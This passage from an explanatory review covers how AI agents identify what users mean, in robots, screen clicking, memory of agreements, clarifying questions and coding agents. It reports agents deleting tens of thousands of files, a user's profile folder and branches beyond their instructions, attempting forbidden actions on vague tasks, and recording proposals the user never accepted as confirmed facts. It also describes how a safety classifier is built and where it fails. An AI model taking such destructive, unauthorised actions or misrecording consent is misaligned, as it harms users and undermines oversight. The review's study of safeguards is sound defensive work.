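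GPT-4.1 also failed to carry corrections forward. One helper told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. The model kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people soon wrote "the checkerboard". Some people adopted the model's code numbers and wrote "put ID0 on 0,0". The partners then shared a name, but only because the person had learned the software's labels, much as people copied the wording of INGRESS's questions.

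Each combination of role and view had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement with practice. Poelitz and colleagues also did not test pairs of people on the same puzzles, and they stress that other models may behave differently.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compares pairs of people with pairs of AI models in a similar game, in which a director describes pictures to a matcher. The people placed 80 per cent of the pictures correctly in the first round and more than 90 per cent by the fourth. The AI models started at 90 per cent and then got worse, and they took as many turns in later rounds as in early ones. Sometimes the AI matcher chose the right picture even though the director's description was wrong, so a correct placement did not always mean the description had worked.

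Agreement is harder still when the partners see a room from different positions. Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating about Space*, had pairs answer questions that neither partner could answer from their own view alone. People were right 95 per cent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 72 per cent of the time when paired with a copy of itself. It was right 92 per cent of the time when identifying objects that both partners could see, but 46 per cent of the time when working out the direction of an object that only its partner could see. A robot facing the user across a counter might therefore agree with her about which kettle she means but misunderstand which side of it she wants.

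### Agreements that have to last until the next session

The tangram pairs agreed on names and used them within the same 25 minutes. A household agent would need to remember the names it agrees on with its user for months. To do this, many agents compress old conversations into short notes and retrieve the relevant ones later. If the agent says, "From now on, I'll take 'the red mug' to mean the one by the sink," its notes should record whether the user agreed.

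Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with standing arrangements, which are similar to agreed names. In one scenario, an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without asking the user. In one version of the conversation she accepts, and in another she moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down in the first case and ask her in the second.

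An agent scored a point only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always asking would score zero. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would score 0.25. The best score across four memory systems and four small, cheap models was 0.23. Giving the models the full conversations instead of notes did not help, as they scored between 0.03 and 0.14.

The notes were often misleading. When two complete personal agents stored their own proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or as facts about her. In the kitchen, the robot might later fetch the mug by the sink because of a rule the user never agreed to, and cite its notes as evidence that she had.

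The systems failed at different stages. With one memory system, 46 per cent of errors arose because the notes left out whether the user had agreed. With another, 55 per cent arose because the agent did not retrieve the relevant note. When the model was given the full conversations, 71 per cent of errors occurred even though the evidence was in its input.

To fix this, the researchers use a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. Software checks the ledger before the agent does anything consequential. With full conversations, this raised the score from 0.06 to 0.56 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.13 to 0.49 for a Qwen model. An agent could also show the user the ledger in plain language so she could strike out anything she had not agreed to.

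Real users often don't make clear whether they agree. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41 per cent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24 per cent. The agents they tested responded to both cases in much the same way.

### When being asked feels like being understood

If models should ask more questions, it matters how the questions affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. Half received an answer directly. The other half first answered two clarification questions about their preferences, then received an answer that followed those preferences.

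Each scenario listed three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. One of the three answers met all three requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant might tell the assistant that she wanted to install the lock herself. The answer would respect this but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the scenario required installation within one week. The researchers wrote the answers in advance with a language model's help, so both groups saw the same number of errors.

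In the table, d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The values for the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| | No questions | Two questions | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant understood what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | −0.54 |
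| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | −0.42 |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% | |
| Answers with a broken requirement accepted | 39% | 52% | |

These are small to medium effects. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. Most of them agreed that the questions had made them trust the answer more, although their ratings of trust in the assistant were not significantly higher than the other group's.

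The questions mostly made people more willing to accept answers. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. Both groups were better than chance at telling the two apart, by a similar margin.

It also mattered whether a question had covered the part of the decision where a requirement was broken. The lock's delivery date, for example, was in a part covered by a question about installation. Other broken requirements were in the part that neither question had covered.

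| | No questions | Error far from the questions | Error near a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the faulty answer | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Named the broken requirement in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later reported having noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Participants accepted errors far from the questions about as often as the group without questions accepted errors, so the extra acceptance was concentrated near what the assistant had asked about. The difference between near and far errors is statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the third. Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Completing an exchange about part of the task may make that part feel settled, or the effect may arise because the paragraph near a question reflected the participant's own preference, while the other paragraph used an option picked at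 random.

The evidence that questions make people miss errors is weaker than the evidence that they make people accept answers. The group with questions named the error in 30 per cent of the faulty answers and the group without questions in 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in the group without questions asked for changes because they disliked the option, which made them look more careful than they were.

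After the kitchen robot asks "The one by the sink?" and the user says "Yes", the user may pay less attention to everything else about the mug. The user might not notice that the robot is about to put it on the wrong side of the kettle. Zheng and colleagues recommend that software check its own work more closely in the areas it has asked about, since the user is likely to check those less.

### Why satisfaction is poor evidence, and why questions may still be worth asking

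Participants who answered questions had some reason to feel understood, because the assistant did follow their preferences. But it broke their requirements as often as before, and their ratings still went up. Their feeling of being understood didn't separate what the assistant had got right from what it had got wrong. The robot that answered only "Got it" when people taught it names had misled them in a similar way. A company that chose between two comprehension checks by asking users which one they liked could therefore pick the one that let more errors through.

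The case for questions is that they can make the answer better in the first place. Even in this experiment, requests for changes based on preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of answers. The researchers fixed the number of broken requirements in advance, so the questions had no chance to reduce them. With a real agent, the number of mistakes that reach the user depends on two things:

$$\text{mistakes that get through}=e\times a$$

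Here e is the share of results that are wrong, and a is the share of wrong results that the user accepts. If questions raise a from 39 to 52 per cent, they must also cut e by more than a quarter for the user to accept fewer wrong results overall, because 39 / 52 is 0.75.

Good questions can help much more than that. When KnowNo could ask for help in an office kitchen, the share of wrong plans fell from 38 to 13 per cent. If people accepted faulty plans at the rates in the table, they would accept about 15 per 100 instructions without questions and about 7 with them. This is only a rough illustration, since it combines a robot experiment that used deliberately ambiguous instructions with people's judgements of written advice. A question about something the agent already had right would not reduce the number of wrong plans and could still make the user less careful.

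To measure both effects, experimenters would need to record what each person meant before the agent said anything. In a kitchen with several similar objects, participants could privately mark on a picture the mug and the spot they had in mind, then give the instruction in their own words. The agent would show its plan, and participants would accept or reject it and rate how well they felt understood. The experimenters could then check the plans against the private marks to see which were right.

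An experiment with four groups would separate the possible causes. The agent would ask the first group nothing. It would ask the second and third groups a question, but use only the second group's replies. The fourth group would give the same information on a form beforehand instead of answering the agent. If the third group felt as well understood as the second but got more wrong mugs, the exchange itself would be producing the feeling of being understood. If the fourth group checked as little as the second, the better fit of the plan would be the more likely cause.

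The researchers would estimate e for each group from the agent's own mistakes. They would also need to plant some errors, both in what the question covered and elsewhere, so that every group had enough faulty plans to catch. They should report both how many wrong plans people accepted and how many right ones people rejected, because otherwise a check that made people reject every plan would look perfect.

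## From 2025: agents that act on files and screens, their wrong targets, and what approvals catch

Agents that work on a computer face the same problem of reference as robots, because they have to work out which button, file or running program the user means. But the user has much less time to stop a mistake. She can watch a robot's arm and call out before it reaches the wrong mug. In September 2026, a developer reported that a computer agent had deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, most of them files it was supposed to leave alone.

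### From "the save button" to a point on the screen

To click "the save button", an agent takes a screenshot and outputs the horizontal and vertical position of the click. Researchers call this task GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) uses the standard test, which counts a click as correct if it falls inside the right button, icon or field.

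The table lists four benchmarks with a high score on each from autumn 2026. The size of ScreenSpot-V2 comes from *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), and its score comes from *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026). The ScreenSpot-Pro score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other two scores come from Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady.

| Benchmark | Requests | What they involve | Score |
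|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 1,272 | Phones, desktop programs and websites | 94.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | Professional software with small icons | 92.7% |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | 510 | Targets that are visible on the screen | 88.4% |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | Desktop programs, with some targets described by function or position | 72.3% |

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. *MHVF* (2026) lists a score of 31 per cent for an early model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7 per cent. Smaller open models still have trouble with icons. One of them, Qwen3-VL, found 14 per cent of the icons in computer-aided design programs from a single look, and 41 per cent with a method that chose areas to inspect more closely.

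Many systems predict the target's position on the full screenshot, then enlarge the area around it and predict again. In Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady's test on ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised one model's score from 73.7 to 82.7 per cent. The second prediction corrected 184 clicks but made 42 correct ones wrong, since enlarging part of the screen can cut off the toolbar or panel that identifies the target.

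Comparing the two looks also helps show when the agent is likely to be wrong. The second position was wrong 10 per cent of the time when it almost coincided with the first, and 40 per cent of the time when it did not. When the positions are further apart, Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady consult another model. An agent that asked the user instead would do so for about a quarter of these requests, and would still make 117 wrong clicks without asking.

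### Where the wrong clicks land

*ConClick* (2026) reports that across five datasets, 74 to 88 per cent of wrong clicks landed on another button, link or field rather than on an empty part of the screen, where a click usually does nothing. In its example, an agent that should click "Review details" clicks "Pay now" instead and may start a payment. Different models sometimes chose the same wrong element.

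Some errors come from matching words too literally. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model asked to click the "First Name" text box instead clicked the "First Name" label above it, which contains the user's words but can't be typed in.

An instruction can fit several things on a screen, as it did with the two red mugs. A page that lists ten files may have ten buttons marked "Delete". Under the usual rule, stated in *WinDOM* (2026), only the labelled target counts as correct, even if the instruction fits several. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) instead grades each click by its effect. Of the clicks that the usual rule rejects, roughly a fifth on one web application and a third on another had the intended effect, for example because two links led to the same page. For 301 instructions, however, the matching elements led to different results, and models did poorly under both kinds of grading.

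Sometimes the target is not on the screen yet. OSWorld-G-Refined has 510 requests and omits the original benchmark's 54 cases with no visible target. *IGG* (2026) tests agents on requests that require them to first scroll, hover or drag something aside. The models did not try dragging in any of the 59 failed attempts that required it.

### A test copy that led to the real files

The same file name can lead to different places, even though it looks more exact than "the red mug". A folder can be a link, which looks like an ordinary folder but opens one stored elsewhere. A name can also change meaning when one program passes it to another. Gizmochina (2026) reported in February that a script from OpenAI's Codex, meant to remove some temporary folders, had emptied a user's entire F: drive because of how it put quotation marks around a folder's location.

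The case of the 55,550 files involved links. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*, a developer told Claude Code to make copies, work on those and leave the originals alone. The agent finished ten of its eleven tasks. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 links to folders in the live project, and the agent's script followed them and deleted what it found. It deleted 7,332 files from the old copy and 48,218 from the live project. It also damaged the project's local history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files.

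The figures come from a Reddit post by the developer, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports has since been deleted, and nobody has confirmed them independently. If the developer's account is right, the agent correctly identified which folder "the mirror" meant but wrongly treated everything it could reach through that folder as part of the copy.

### A home folder taken for a backup

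In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a different mistake, in which an agent asked to make a backup deleted the developer's profile folder, which holds a user's documents and settings. The agent seems to have been using a command-line program that writes the Windows folder `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. It didn't recognize this form of the path and mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place.

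The user had never mentioned this folder. The agent had invented a description, "the backup I put in the wrong place", that fit nothing on the computer. The agent then deleted the closest match.

### "Cancel my job" and "clean up old branches"

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, keeps a log of similar incidents among its own staff, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts two examples from that log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to cancel it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

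In the other, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, and they can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or both. The agent searched the server for matching names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The table estimates whether each of three checks would have caught these mistakes.

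| | Approval prompt with the raw command | Preview of what would change | Comparison with the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Probably not, because even an expert could miss that the script follows links | Yes, if it counted the files and gave their real locations | Probably not, because replacing the copy was part of the task |
| Home folder | Only if the user recognised the location | Yes, because it would show the user's own documents | Probably, because the user asked for a backup and not a deletion |
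| "My job" | Only if the user knew the job's number | Yes, if it gave the job's owner | Yes, because the user had not named that job |
| "Old branches" | Only if the user noticed that the command applied to the server | Yes, if it marked the shared branches | Yes, because the user had not mentioned the server |

The preview does best because it describes the actual targets, while the command only names them. To produce the preview, software would have to follow every link and look up every owner before anything changed. Someone who has never written a program can also understand a warning like "48,218 of these files are outside the test copy."

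### What people approve and what they reject

Many agents rely on approval prompts. Users of Claude Code accept 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

These rates come from ordinary use, where nobody recorded which actions were right. Most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve most of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a mistake. The contrast still suggests that users think about the plans they are shown. A plan describes in ordinary sentences what the agent will do, whereas a prompt may contain only a line of code.

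Anthropic tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate did not change.

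The testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at home. They worked in an environment built for the study, so their own files were not at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have thought their job was to finish the coding task. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a feature that lets its agents work longer without interruption.

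The study also provides little evidence about wrong targets. A command that would wipe a disk looks dangerous whatever the user asked for, but a checker can't tell that the agent is about to cancel job 4471 instead of job 4417 unless it knows which one the user meant. The user might catch this mistake more reliably than software because she knows which job she meant, or she might approve the command just as quickly. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

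The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model judged how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

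### Checking an action against the user's own words

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans for individuals and teams. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps, so people who do not program will increasingly depend on the classifier.

The agent can read and search files without being checked by the classifier, and the 2026 design also lets it edit files inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it checks again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

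It checks each action against a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or changes to other people's jobs, and a list of exceptions. It then considers whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order to start.

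The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent that has chosen the wrong job might write that the job "is definitely agent-owned", and a classifier given this explanation might be misled by it. The household verifier described earlier had the same weakness. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on its test of unauthorised actions when it was given the agent's messages and search results. A version given only the actions caught the most dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

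Another reason Anthropic leaves out search results is that a web page or file the agent reads may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, and a classifier that never receives them can't follow them. But without those results, the classifier can't determine whose job it is when the agent cancels "job abc123".

### Consent to a related action

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 cases, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent.

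In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related request as permission. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of those changes. This was one way to clean them up, but the user had not agreed to it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

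The scope of a user's consent is the set of actions she has allowed and the things she has allowed them on. Suppose the user in the kitchen says "clear the counter", and the robot drops mug A in the bin. This clears the counter, as she asked, but she didn't agree to lose the mug. Permission to throw away a chipped plate yesterday doesn't cover a chipped mug today either. If the robot checked only whether an action serves her request, both actions would pass.

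Anthropic tried to solve this by rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that did more good than harm. Anthropic compares the 17 per cent with what users would otherwise do. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who had turned off approval prompts altogether, but it may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### When the request does not state its limits

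Researchers outside the company have found much higher miss rates when users don't state the limits of a request. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built 128 such tasks, including cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which each have their own automatic checker. An answer key defined what each agent was allowed to change.

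The table shows the share of requests in which the agent tried to change something it shouldn't have. This share varied greatly with how the user identified the target. A "ticket" is a numbered entry in a list of tasks.

| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
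| By a range of tickets, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

The checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of the forbidden actions and also blocked some allowed ones. Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that the checkers could tell forbidden actions from allowed ones.

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade the action was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without adding "but only mine". A checker could not have known such a rule, but it could have stopped the agent to let the user supply it. The researchers therefore added one sentence stating the limits to each request and gave the checkers the same actions again.

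| | Forbidden actions approved, before | After | Allowed actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence also helped the agents, which attempted no forbidden actions when they repeated all 128 tasks with it. With the original requests, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions, and a more capable model from the same company did no better, missing 82.

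The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user may not know what to rule out, and the researchers did not test partial or mistaken limits. The tasks also leave the limits unclear on purpose, so the miss rates do not describe everyday use.

Other studies also found that agents tend to guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents crossed at least one limit in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs when given harmless but incomplete instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such behaviour as a failure of authorisation rather than ability. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent.

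Stating the limits does not help a checker that cannot identify the target. A command to cancel a job contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test with nine models, checkers that were given the limits but not the search results missed 60 per cent of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they were given both. Such misses are a drawback of hiding search results from the classifier. Software could prevent some of them by looking up the job's owner and giving the classifier only that fact. Anthropic now does something similar by showing the classifier the project's current state before commands that discard unsaved work.

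A checker can also rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

### Which checks suit a non-expert

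Asking a non-expert to approve every action works badly. She can't read the commands, and the testers' results suggest that after 50 prompts she will stop very few mistakes. Prompts are more useful if they are rare and describe a consequence, such as "Cancel Priya's job, which has been running for three days?"

She can better judge a plan, because it is in ordinary language and comes before any work is done. Plans can reveal a wrong requirement, such as an intention to clean up the shared server, but they reveal a wrong target only if they list the specific items involved. "Delete the old test copy and build a new one" was a good plan, and the developer would have had no reason to reject it.

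Automatic checks need none of her attention and are unaffected by fatigue. They also help weaker agents most. In OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, automatic review cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But a checker can use only what she wrote and what the software shows it. She can make the check more effective by naming the target and adding a limit in plain words, such as "only the drafts I wrote, and nothing in the shared folder". An agent could also ask her for the limit. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, continues with work that does not depend on it, and waits for her reply before making consequential decisions.

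Reversible actions protect her even when every other check has failed, because nobody has to identify the right target in advance. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that an agent had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. The professor restored them from Dropbox. The developer with the test copy had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and the agent's script had damaged the history stored beside the files. A backup has to be somewhere the agent cannot change. Anthropic lets its agent edit project files unchecked partly because programmers keep a history of every version, but someone with a folder of lecture notes may have no such history.

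The user also has to notice the loss in time. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong files 100 times, an automatic check misses 17 of these mistakes, and deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days. If the user notices three-quarters of the losses within those 30 days, about four become permanent. If she relied on approval prompts instead and caught 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, as the testers did, about 22 would. These numbers combine results from different kinds of mistakes, so they are only an illustration.

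The agent should reserve its approval prompts for actions that can't be undone, such as making a payment, sending a message or cancelling a job that has run for three days. If the user asks it to "clean up my old drafts", it can list the drafts it finds, move them to the bin and tell her how to restore them. It needs to ask only before it empties the bin.
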